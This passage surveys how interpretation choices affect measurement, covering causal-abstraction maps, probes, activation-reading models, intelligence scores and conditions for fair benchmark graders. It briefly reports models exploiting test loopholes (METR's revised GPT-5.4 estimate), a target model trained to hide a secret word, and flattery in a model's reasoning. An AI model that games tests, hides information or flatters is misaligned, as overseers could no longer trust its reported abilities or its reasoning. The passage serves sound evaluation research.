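Wolpert and Korbel also see that limiting the mappings to polynomial time may be too strict. If the system can do more than a polynomial-time machine, we might want the mappings to be as powerful as the system. They propose requiring only that the mappings be reducible to the system's own computation. Taken literally, this would allow the encodings they wanted to exclude, because an encoding that contains the final result is reducible to the computation that produces it.

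### Matching any algorithm to any network

Recent research on the inner workings of neural networks includes a version of the waterfall argument supported by a proof and experiments. A neural network turns its input into successive layers of numbers, called activations, and the last layer determines the output. To test whether the network follows a particular algorithm, researchers look for a map between its activations and the algorithm's variables. They then change the activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

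*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. A map specifies which part of the model's activations supposedly holds that variable. To test the map, researchers run the model on another sentence, in which the person named first is the giver, and copy that part of the activations into the run on the original sentence. The algorithm now predicts "Kristi", and the map gets credit if the model does too. The map's score is the share of such swaps in which the model and the algorithm agree.

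An alignment map settles which part of the activations to copy. Most researchers use linear maps, which do little more than rotate the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any such map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as finite strings of text can.
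- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. The researchers show that, if we ignore the rounding of numbers, the second almost surely holds before training begins for transformers, the usual architecture of language models. The second assumption is also the one that causes the problem. If every input produces different activations, a map can use the activations to identify the input and assign it whatever value the algorithm would have computed, much like the table that turned every 17 into the right answer.

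The researchers also trained such maps, because a proof that they exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned to name the right person in sentences like the one about the mango. With flexible maps, the algorithm matched models of every size, and it matched them on 100 percent of swaps when their parameters were still random. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task. A randomly initialised model has learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

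The results for the largest model show how much depends on the map. The model began to get the task right after about 3,000 steps of training. With a map eight layers deep, the match was nearly perfect from the start of training. With a linear map, the match rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues are drawn to the view that linear maps show what the model really does, but they say they can't justify it formally, and they note that linear maps, too, sometimes score higher than the model does on the task.

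Researchers may miss information that the network stores in a complicated way if they allow only simple maps, but complicated maps may lead them to find algorithms that aren't there. The paper finds no principled way to balance these risks. It does report a useful check, in which the match broke down when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the map's training data.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem to Putnam's and Searle's arguments. They consider the theorem the stronger argument, because philosophers had hoped that requiring causes to match, as well as sequences of states, would keep a waterfall from counting as an implementation of an algorithm. They define implementation relative to a class of admissible translations between network and algorithm, but don't specify which translations are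 admissible. They are inclined to accept any translation, since a perfect one lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms.

They deny that every implementation is an explanation. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the two comparisons. We would then expect the child to succeed with arrows too. Complicated maps tend to fail this kind of test, as happened with the unfamiliar names.

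Geiger and colleagues also mention that Sutter's group found such maps very hard to learn. That is true for one algorithm, which copies part of its input. In a small network, the maps learned for it never got much above 50 percent. But the maps for the mango sentences were learnable, so difficulty of learning isn't a dependable safeguard.

### Probes and control tasks

The same difficulty came up in an older debate about probes, which are small models that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe's success does not by itself show that the network represents parts of speech, because the probe is also trained and may have learned the task itself, using the activations only to identify the word.

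In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this with control tasks. To make one for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. No network could represent these tags as a fact about language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They defined

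selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe gets 95 percent on real parts of speech and 70 percent on random tags, while a larger probe gets 97 and 93. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is only 4 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe. Its 97 percent is weak evidence about the network because it does almost as well on random tags.

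Hewitt and Liang found that probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer of ELMo, a language model, than on the second. But the second-layer probes were considerably more selective, so it was no longer clear which layer represented parts of speech better.

Sutter and colleagues place their result in this debate, which they say was never settled. Other researchers have proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together, or measuring how compactly a probe can describe the labels. Control tasks detect an interpreter that memorises, but they can miss one that relies on its own prior knowledge, which matters for graders. An interpreter that already knows English grammar could do badly on random tags and still supply the real ones from that knowledge, so it would appear highly selective.

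### Information that a decoder can use

One can also drop the question of what the activations contain and ask what a given kind of decoder can get out of them. Xu and colleagues made this precise in 2020. Let *X* be the data, *Y* the thing to predict, and *V* a class of permitted decoders. The usable information is

*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H_V*(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that decoders in *V* can reach when predicting *Y* from *X*, and *H_V*(*Y*) is the lowest they can reach without seeing *X*. If *V* contains every possible decoder, the difference between the two is the standard measure of information that Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s.

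Suppose *X* is the result of two fair coin tosses, *a* and *b*, written as 0 or 1, and *Y* is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. An unrestricted decoder gets one bit of information about *Y*, since the tosses determine it. Now let *V* contain only decoders that multiply each toss by a weight, add the results and turn the total into a probability. The usable information is then zero, because none of these decoders predicts *Y* better on average than one that always gives a probability of 50%.

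Adding the product *ab* to the data as a third number lets the same weak decoders get arbitrarily close to the full bit, because *Y* equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab* exactly. Under this measure, unlike Shannon's, processing the data can add information about *Y*, because the processing can do computation that the decoder couldn't.

This makes the trade-off easier to state but doesn't resolve it. A claim that a network "contains" some information is incomplete until someone says which decoders are permitted. The same is true of a claim that a model's output contains the answer, because a grader that rewrites the output before reading it can add usable information, as the product did.

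### Language models that read activations

Researchers have recently tried using whole language models as probes. They insert activations from a target model into a second model, the reader, and ask it in plain English what the activations represent. The reader is a very strong decoder, with broad knowledge of the world and the ability to write a plausible answer to almost any question.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested whether readers report anything beyond the text given to the target. It used a popular set of questions, such as what currency a country uses, and two established methods. One trains the reader for the purpose, and the other, Patchscopes, inserts activations into a model without this training. For comparison, an ordinary model received only the original text. With Llama 3.1, an open model with 8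 billion parameters, the trained reader and the text-only model both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38.

A reader could reach such scores by working out from the activations what the text was and then answering from general knowledge. The researchers tested this by training a separate model to reconstruct the text and passing the reconstruction to a second model that never saw the activations. The second model scored 0.82 on the currency questions, against 0.79 for the trained reader. It did somewhat worse on some other categories, including athletes' sports, but well enough to show that these questions can't distinguish a reader that interprets a model's thinking from one that only recovers the text.

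They then trained target models on the biographies of invented people. When a person's tastes fitted the stereotypes attached to their name, the trained reader scored 0.72 on countries of origin. When they shuffled the tastes and countries among the names, its score fell to 0.03. With wholly fictional people and attributes, which the target had learned and the reader had never seen, both methods scored 0.00 on everything.

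The last experiment reversed the arrangement, so that the reader had learned about the fictional people and the target hadn't. A faithful reader should have had no information about them to extract from the target, but the readers scored between 0.12 and 0.50. Guessing may explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

Patchscopes produces one output for each layer of the reader, and is scored as correct if the answer appears in any of them. On favourite sports, where the number of possible answers is limited, a method with many attempts will sometimes name the right one by chance. This probably explains why Patchscopes still scored 0.24 on that task after the shuffling, while the trained reader, which produces one output, scored 0.08.

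Later readers seem to do better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains readers on a wider mix of tasks and tests them on information absent from the target's input, such as a secret word that the target has learned to hide. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.6 percent accuracy on secret words. Keeping only the questions on which at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 percent, but left only 19.4 percent of the questions. A reader can't find a secret word in the input text or work it out from general knowledge, so this is good evidence that some readers get information from activations.

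The old problem persists in other uses. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* finds that many apparent successes come from paraphrasing nearby text, and that the reader can sometimes answer using its own abilities as a language model. The answers are often vague, and readers tend to make things up when asked for detail. In one example from the blog post *current activation oracles are hard to use*, the target was calculating the number of ways to arrange plates in a circle, and the reader began to discuss the letters in BANANA.

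Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a target's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausible to answer from the target's activations on it. Training on these questions made readers more specific and raised their scores.

They also found a case where the grader hid what a reader had picked up. The grader used only the reader's final word, and this reader tended to answer "No" to everything, so its accuracy at detecting flattery in a model's reasoning was 0.50, no better than chance. But when one case with flattery and one without were picked at random, the reader gave more weight to "Yes" in the case with flattery 83 percent of the time.

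In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This checks the first model better than asking whether its descriptions sound right, because a fluent but made-up description shouldn't help the second model. The older worry partly remains, because the input text determines the activation, so a description that merely repeated the text could also help a capable model rebuild it.

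### The choice of universal machine

The most general attempt to score intelligence also depends on an interpretation. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent as its average success over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. For an agent *π*, the score is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over the environments *μ*. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected reward in *μ*, between 0 and 1, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *μ*. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because *K* is uncomputable, but the score was meant as an objective standard.

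The length of a program depends on the programming language or, in theoretical terms, on the universal Turing machine that runs it. Moving to another universal machine changes *K* by at most a constant, since one machine can run a fixed program that imitates the other. This hardly matters for many purposes, but in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that it matters a great deal for this score. For any computable agent, there is a universal machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The agent that is optimal under one machine also scores close to the minimum under some other machine.

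An agent that always presses the same button can score within a thousandth of the best possible agent if the universal machine is chosen to favor it. In one environment, the agent gets full reward for pressing that button and nothing once it does anything else. A new machine can be built on which the one-bit program 0 produces this environment and every program from the old machine still works if ten 1s precede it. The new machine is therefore also universal. The button environment now has a weight of 1/2, while all the programs carried over from the old machine have a total weight of at most 1/1,024, so the agent can lose at most that much by doing badly in them.

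The constant here is only ten bits, but each bit halves the weight of everything else. The machine also needs little time or memory, since it only has to store one short program. A limit on resources would not rule it out, just as it did not rule out the table of corrections for GSM8K. One could require the universal machine to be simple, but one would first have to choose another machine to measure its simplicity.

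## Conditions a grader should meet

An interpretation can store the result even when its time and memory are limited, so conditions for graders have to cover how people make the rules and what information the rules can use, as well as how much computation the rules require.

The seven conditions in the table combine ideas from computability and complexity theory with rules that some evaluators already follow. They are not a published standard.

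| Condition | What it requires | Idea behind it | A grader that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed rules | The evaluator settles the rules before seeing the outputs that count. | An undecidable set becomes decidable in a notation built around it. | After reading the outputs, the evaluator adds a rule that rescues a favoured model's answers. |
| 2. Blind extraction | The extractor works without the key. | A reader who takes the string for *n* to mean *f*(*n*) has to compute *f*. | The extractor returns whichever number in the output is closest to the key. |
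| 3. Single answer | Each output yields at most one answer. | In a notation, each string names one number. | The grader gives the point if any guess in a list is right. |
| 4. Removal | Little of the score remains when an uninformative text replaces the output. | Aaronson conjectures that a waterfall adds nothing to a program that plays chess with it. | The grader corrects every answer from a table. |
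| 5. Uniform rules | The same rules apply to every system and question. | In Rescorla's uniform notations, a string names the same number as an input and as an output. | The grader strips units from one developer's outputs only. |
| 6. Stable verdicts | Harmless rewording doesn't change the verdict. | Whatever is computable in one acceptable one-to-one notation is computable in all of them. | The grader accepts `616` and rejects `616.00`. |
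| 7. Readable answers | The intended user could read the output in the same way. | People must be able to read and use an acceptable notation. | The grader spells out the answer from the first letter of each sentence. |

### Keeping the answer out of the rules

A grader should be fixed before the evaluator sees the outputs. Wolpert and Korbel contrast digital computers, whose designers decide which voltages stand for which symbols before anyone runs them, with natural systems such as cells and turbulent flows, for which a scientist has to choose a reading. An evaluator who writes the grader after seeing the outputs is similarly free to choose how to interpret them. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, froze its judge before grading any of the benchmark's planning briefs.

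Fixing the rules early is harder for open-ended tasks, because nobody can foresee every good response. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lets evaluators refine a rubric on early outputs if they record each change and its effect. It also tells them to tune their protocol on different questions from the ones behind the reported score. As a starting point it suggests 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final run. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that leaves only 100 to 150 for the score, so meeting this condition costs some precision. (With a very large set, a smaller share is enough for tuning.)

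If a bug in the grader comes to light only after the final run, it is better to fix it than to keep to the rule. The evaluator can then grade every system's stored outputs again and publish both scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) praises a similar practice at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new software, it reported the change and evaluated models again under the new set-up.

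*BALSAM* (2025), an Arabic benchmark, is a useful model for blind extraction. Its extractor is a language model that receives the question and the output but not the key, and is instructed to copy out the answer unmodified. The extractor could still solve the question itself, and an instruction is weak protection against that. Searching the output for the returned text would be a stronger check, since an answer the extractor made up usually wouldn't be there. *Vela* (2026) also separates extraction from comparison. Extraction doesn't need the hidden answers, and an ordinary program does the comparison.

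Uniform rules still have to treat some questions differently, because a benchmark may ask for a date in one place and a number in another. The scorer in *Vela* applies each answer format only to the subquestion it belongs to. This is harmless as long as the rule depends on a question type the evaluator declared in advance, not on the answer key or on which system answered.

The rules also have to cover invalid outputs. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) has systems report the faults in a model under review, and counts an invalid output as missing all of them. This prevents a system from improving its score by returning unreadable output on hard cases.

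A grader can apply the same rules to every model and still make more errors on some models than on others. If it reads only what follows `ANSWER:`, it will mark more correct answers wrong for a model that tends to omit the marker, which can make comparisons between models misleading.

### Hedged answers and constant answers

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gave its judge both the right answer and a wrong one. It told the judge to mark an output correct if any part of it agreed with the right answer, and incorrect only if it agreed with the wrong answer or contradicted the right one. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and replies that it is either Sydney or Canberra, the reply fits both descriptions, so the judge has to choose which of the two cities to count as the model's answer.

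A limit on answer length helps a little. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), an answer to a question about a passage gets full credit if it contains the reference answer and is no longer than five times the reference's length or the reference plus fifteen tokens, whichever is larger. This stops a model from scoring by repeating the whole passage, but a one-token reference still allows sixteen tokens, enough to list several guesses. The extractor in *BALSAM* takes only the first answer it finds, so lists earn no extra credit, but a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it fails.

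A rule that checks whether something appears anywhere in the output can also count against a system. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* treats a response as endorsing a developer's claim if one paragraph adopts it, even if another challenges it, so hedging lowers the score instead of raising it.

The removal condition catches a different fault. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records that a model flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are right). If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of *π*, so

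F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, and the program scores 0.690 without reading any of them. It ranks above five of the 21 real models on the list. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although they could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Under balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the same program scores 0.5. That is still half of the maximum, so "little of the score" has to mean little above the score from guessing.

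### What counts as the same answer

An evaluator has to decide which changes of wording are harmless. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a test of how well models find facts in long documents, told its judge to accept a paraphrase if it didn't add, remove or change information. This rule works for `$616.00` and "616 dollars", but it is less clear how it applies to "about $600" or to a right answer with an extra remark. To check that harmless changes don't affect the verdict, an evaluator can list the permitted changes in advance, apply them to real outputs and count how many verdicts flip.

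Evaluators usually compare a grader with people to find out whether a user would read an answer as the grader does, but the result depends on what those people are told to do. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, two of the researchers graded 235 outputs by the same criteria as their judge, and the agreement was strong. This is good evidence that the judge followed its instructions, but it doesn't show that a user would judge the answers the same way. For example, someone who asked for a capital city might not be satisfied with an answer that names two.

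*MA-Bench* had four planners grade 190 rubric items and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.54 against the planners' majority verdict, while the planners averaged 0.43 with one another. The judge did well by that standard. But if experts agree only this much about whether a plan meets a criterion, the intended users don't all share one reading of it, and no grader can fully meet the condition.

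### Where the analogy with encodings breaks

Unlike an encoding, which must not contain the answers, a grader has to contain them or at least be able to recognise them. A judge may also be far more capable than the system it grades. So Aaronson's requirement that a translation be too weak to solve the task can apply only to the part of the grader that forms the answer, which is usually the extractor.

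Sometimes the comparator also forms the answer. If a model asked for 17 × 23 replies "17 × 23", the extractor may copy that reply correctly. A comparator that evaluates expressions will then do the multiplication itself, find that the result matches the key, 391, and give the point.

When evaluators can't make a judge weak, they can limit what it sees. The judge in *MA-Bench* never receives the documents that the planning task is based on, so it can't fill a gap in a brief from its reading of the scenario. *MA-Bench* also repeats every result with a judge from another provider. Neither measure removes the judge's general knowledge, which may be enough to complete a vague answer.

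The most important gap is that nobody has found an agreed test like the computable successor for essays, plans or medical advice. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem, and Sutter and colleagues recommend that people choose the permitted maps case by case. So for open-ended tasks, "harmless" and "intended user" remain matters of judgement, and two careful evaluators can meet all seven conditions with graders that disagree.

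The conditions can also conflict. The answer to the milk problem could be written as "By selling 176 gallons, Mrs. Lim earned $616" or "Mrs. Lim earned $616 by selling 176 gallons." An extractor that accepts any number handles both sentences but finds two answers in each. One that takes the last number finds a single answer, but its verdict depends on word order. A language model used as the extractor could tell earnings from gallons in either sentence, but it could also do the subtraction and multiplication if the model being tested had left them out. Requiring the `ANSWER:` line seems the best compromise here, since it gives up some stability in exchange for an extractor that can't do arithmetic.

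### Related conditions in the literature

*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) lists what a physical system needs before anyone can use it as a computer: a well-tested theory of the device, a way to encode inputs and decode outputs, and at least one basic operation. The device's decoded final state must also match the result of the abstract computation. The paper also requires an entity to do the encoding and decoding. If a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation, it hasn't been calculating, because it can't connect the keys with the mathematics.

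These requirements support fixed rules and readable answers, but they don't limit how much of the computation the decoding can do. *Physical Computing* (2022) objects that the account risks the same problem as Putnam's, which implies that almost any object computes. The removal condition is meant to set that limit for graders.

Horsman and colleagues also discuss a 2011 experiment that seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. A badly connected cable had given the arrivals a wrong time stamp, so a fault in the apparatus looked like a failure of relativity. Experimenters guard against this by testing the apparatus separately. A grader can be tested in the same way by running it on outputs whose correct score is known.

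Quigley and Maynard (2026) draw a sharper line between system and instrument in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, which addresses symbol grounding, the question of how a symbol such as "cat" comes to be about cats. They require auditors to declare their standard, tolerances and the disturbances they will test. They describe the system's own mechanisms without reference to the auditor's standard, much as blind extraction keeps the key away from the extractor. If the auditor supplies the device that reads meanings out of the system, that device counts as part of the instrument, and an audit fails if it presents the device as the system's own.

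By this rule, an extractor is always part of the instrument, and every benchmark score depends on it. That seems right, but the rule doesn't distinguish a harmless extractor from one that supplies answers, since both come from the evaluator. The seven conditions are mainly tests of what a grader's parts do. As Quigley and Maynard concede, declaring a standard lets other people inspect it and try alternatives but doesn't make it the right one, and that limit also applies here.

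A good grader also can't make a test measure more than its questions cover. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes. They give the same answer to every question about that map, but when they receive reports about the connections in a new environment, only one of them can build a new map. No grader could detect this difference from their answers about the first map, so full marks on those questions justify a claim that a system can use a map but don't settle whether it can make one.

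According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A grader that supplies answers would damage internal validity even if its results were perfectly reproducible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. For instance, developers should describe how they created the grading criteria and say whether they compared an automatic grader with people or with other graders. The 28 criteria cover only reporting, so a developer can satisfy them with a poor grader by describing it fully.

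### Strict or tolerant

When several graders meet the conditions about equally well, the choice between them should depend on what each kind of error costs. Suppose an evaluator thinks that an unclear output contains the right answer with probability *p*. Let *c_F* be the cost of false credit and *c_M* the cost of missed credit. Giving the point has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_F*, and withholding it has an expected cost of *p* × *c_M*. The evaluator should give the point when

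*p* > *c_F* / (*c_F* + *c_M*)

If false credit is nine times as bad as missed credit, a grader should give credit only when the output is at least 90 percent likely to be right. That threshold drops to 10 percent if missed credit is nine times as bad as false credit.

A developer who announces that a model can do something should accept strict grading, because false credit would make the announcement untrue. The judge in *MA-Bench* fails any item that a brief doesn't clearly satisfy and gives no partial credit. Strict grading can score a model too low. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, the judge and a human grader differed mainly over wordy, partly correct answers, which the judge had to mark 0 but a person might have given some credit. This is acceptable for a claim of achievement, since the claim is still true if the model is somewhat better than its score.

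In tests for dangerous abilities, missing a right answer becomes a worse error than accepting a wrong one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that arguments for a system's safety often assume that a model can't do harm with an ability it didn't show in tests. Under that assumption, every right answer that the extractor fails to read is counted as evidence of safety.

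McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In their worked example, a score below 60 percent is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, while 60 percent or more calls for further testing. Suppose a model answers 64 percent of the questions correctly, but the grader rejects correct answers worth 6 percentage points and accepts wrong answers worth 1. The model scores 59 percent, so the developer rules out an ability that should have been tested further.

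Guidance from 2025 and 2026 supports matching the grader to the decision, though mostly in general terms. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends tailoring the scoring method to the decisions it will inform. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool, where one firm may want to avoid missing strong candidates and another to filter out weak ones. OpenAI says scoring should stay fixed for claims that compare systems. For claims about capability, it applies the term "measurement failure" to avoidable under-elicitation, meaning a set-up that keeps a model from showing what it can do. OpenAI is mainly concerned with tools and computing budgets, but an extractor that discards right answers also hides what a model can do.

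Developers can also leave a margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes safety buffers, in which reaching the pass mark on a set of tests indicates that a model is still some distance from a dangerous threshold. This distance can be measured in computing power or months. If the grader fails to credit right answers, the model is closer to the threshold than its score indicates, so a developer who relies on a buffer needs to estimate how many right answers the grader misses.

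A grader should accept different ways of expressing an answer, but only if the model did the task. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI agent can complete. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successes and excluded those in which the model had exploited a loophole. Accepting loopholes would be a mistake even in a test for dangerous abilities, since exploiting the test is weak evidence of the danger in question. False alarms also cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about thresholds for auditing companies, where some people would rather accept burdensome audits of safe systems and others would rather risk missing a dangerous one.

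More evidence can sometimes reduce both errors. The grader in *SLBench* (2026), which looks for unsafe actions by AI agents, requires positive evidence that something unsafe happened, so it doesn't penalise an agent that merely discusses a risk. It also checks several places for that evidence, including files, command histories and changes to stored code, so it is less likely to overlook a violation.

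Where better evidence isn't available, an evaluator can run a strict and a tolerant grader on the same outputs. Suppose the strict grader passes 52 percent of them, and the tolerant one passes those and others, for a total of 63 percent. With a threshold of 60 percent, the developer can neither rule out the ability nor claim that the model has it. A person should read the 11 percent of outputs on which the graders disagree.

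## Choosing the answer format and the room to answer

Before the run, the evaluator sets a maximum output length, chooses between written answers and probabilities, and may require a format such as JSON. Any of these decisions can make a capable model look weak by limiting what it can write. Grading the saved outputs again won't help, because they don't include answers the model had no chance to write.

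### Room to finish

A generation cap is the maximum number of tokens a model can produce for one answer. The software stops the model at the cap, even in the middle of a calculation. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and changed only the cap.

| Cap in tokens | Score (%) | Outputs cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
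| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

The last column, the truncation rate, shows the cause. With a limit of eight tokens, the software cut off every output, so the score of 0.08 percent (one problem) is almost no evidence of how well the model does arithmetic. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it cut off about three outputs, so raising the limit further could correct very few answers.

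A truncated output can still score a point. At 256 tokens only 40.8 percent of the outputs finished, but 51.55 percent scored, so at least a tenth of all outputs scored despite being cut off. Some had probably given the answer before the cut. In others, the extractor may have picked a number out of unfinished working that happened to match the key. In a separate run Verma turned on the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. With a cap of 256 tokens the reasoning used up all the room and no output contained an answer, yet the score was 8.4 percent, presumably from numbers in the reasoning.

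Verma recommends choosing a cap by raising it in steps on questions kept apart from the final test, and recording the score, the truncation rate, the output lengths and the reason each output stopped. The score rises and then levels off, and the evaluator takes the smallest cap that brings it within a chosen tolerance of this plateau and keeps truncation acceptably low. The evaluator then confirms the cap on fresh questions. In the table, a two-point tolerance would allow a cap of 512 tokens, while a one-point tolerance would require 1,024. The evaluator needs to repeat this process for a new model, prompt, task or reasoning mode.

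Setting the token cap too high does little harm on a task like this. When Verma raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, seven final answers changed, none of them from wrong to right, and the average output grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens. Asking the model to be brief is a poor substitute for a high cap, because the model may not keep to the requested length. When prompted to use 256 tokens of thinking, Qwen3-8B used 433 on average, and when prompted to use 1,024, it used 735.

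A low truncation rate matters for comparisons too, because anything that shortens the outputs can look like an improvement in ability. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) told models to answer in telegraphic language. One small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, scored 35.3 points higher on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. But the extractor had found an answer in only 49 percent of the full-sentence outputs, against 88 percent of the telegraphic ones. If the model was right in 90 percent of the readable outputs both times, that difference alone would raise the score by 35 points. The full-sentence outputs had a cap of 400 tokens, so truncation may explain many of the parse failures. Adeyemi and colleagues attribute the gain to the extractor, and report such gains as real only when it finds an answer in at least 95 percent of the full-sentence outputs.

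### Written answers and probabilities

An evaluator can score a multiple-choice test without having the model write an answer. The software gives the model a question, looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. This is fast and never produces a parse failure, but it assumes that the model would give its letter as the next token.

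Verma ran Qwen3-14B in four set-ups on the same 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of school, university and professional subjects. Some set-ups used the chat format, which puts markers around the question to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some put five solved examples before the question.

| Prompt | What the grader read | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format, no examples | Written answer | 77.20 |
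| Chat format, five examples | Written answer | 75.20 |
| Plain text, five examples | Probabilities of the options | 75.80 |
| Chat format | Probabilities of the letters at the start of the reply | 21.10 |

Random guessing on four options would score about 25 percent. The last set-up failed because the chat format didn't reliably put the letter at the position the grader checked. A plain prompt can end with "Answer:", which makes a letter the likely next token. A chat reply might begin with "The", or with a marker that opens its reasoning. The four letters then share a tiny probability at that position, and their ranking means little.

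The same comparison between written answers and letter probabilities produced a gap of 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points on Mistral-7B, so there is no standard correction. Verma didn't isolate why the model families differ. The 12.6-point gap is probably the most misleading, because a score that is 12 points too low can seem plausible, while an evaluator who sees a good model score 21 percent will look for a bug.

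These results come from one author's runs, so the exact gaps may not hold elsewhere. Biderman and colleagues' result with GPT-NeoX-20B and lettered options is independent evidence that the way options are presented can hide what a model knows, though it doesn't confirm Verma's numbers. The order of the solved examples can also matter. When Verma shuffled the same five examples for Qwen3-8B, the model's MMLU score ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 percent over five orders.

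Reading probabilities at the first position also leaves the model no tokens for working through the problem. That did little harm to the plain-text run on MMLU, where the model can answer many questions from recall. It would probably do much more harm on a problem that takes several steps, like the one about Mrs. Lim's milk.

### Requesting JSON and enforcing it

JSON is a format that stores data in named fields so that other programs can read it. For the milk problem, an evaluator might want one field with the reasoning and another containing 616, which would make extraction easy. The evaluator can request this in the prompt, or enforce it with grammar-constrained decoding. In that method, software checks at each step which tokens would keep the output valid, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest:

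*p′*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / (total probability of the valid tokens), for each valid token *t*

Enforcing an answer format can push a model toward an answer it wouldn't otherwise have given. Suppose the model has reached the answer field and assigns a probability of 0.80 to a dollar sign, as the start of "$616", 0.12 to a 1, as the start of "176 × 3.50", and 0.08 to a 6. If the field accepts only digits, the dollar sign is excluded and the probabilities of 1 and 6 rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. The model will now most likely begin with 1, and since the field doesn't accept a multiplication sign, it may well answer 176.

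Asking for a specific format can also hurt performance because the model has to solve the problem and produce the format in the same text, so it often writes less working.

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that format restrictions lowered accuracy. Engineers at .txt, a company that makes software for structured output, replied that the structured answers had been tested with worse prompts, and that the loss disappeared with better ones. Many later researchers assumed that the loss was real and that enforcing the format caused it, and they tried to correct the way enforcement distorts the model's probabilities.

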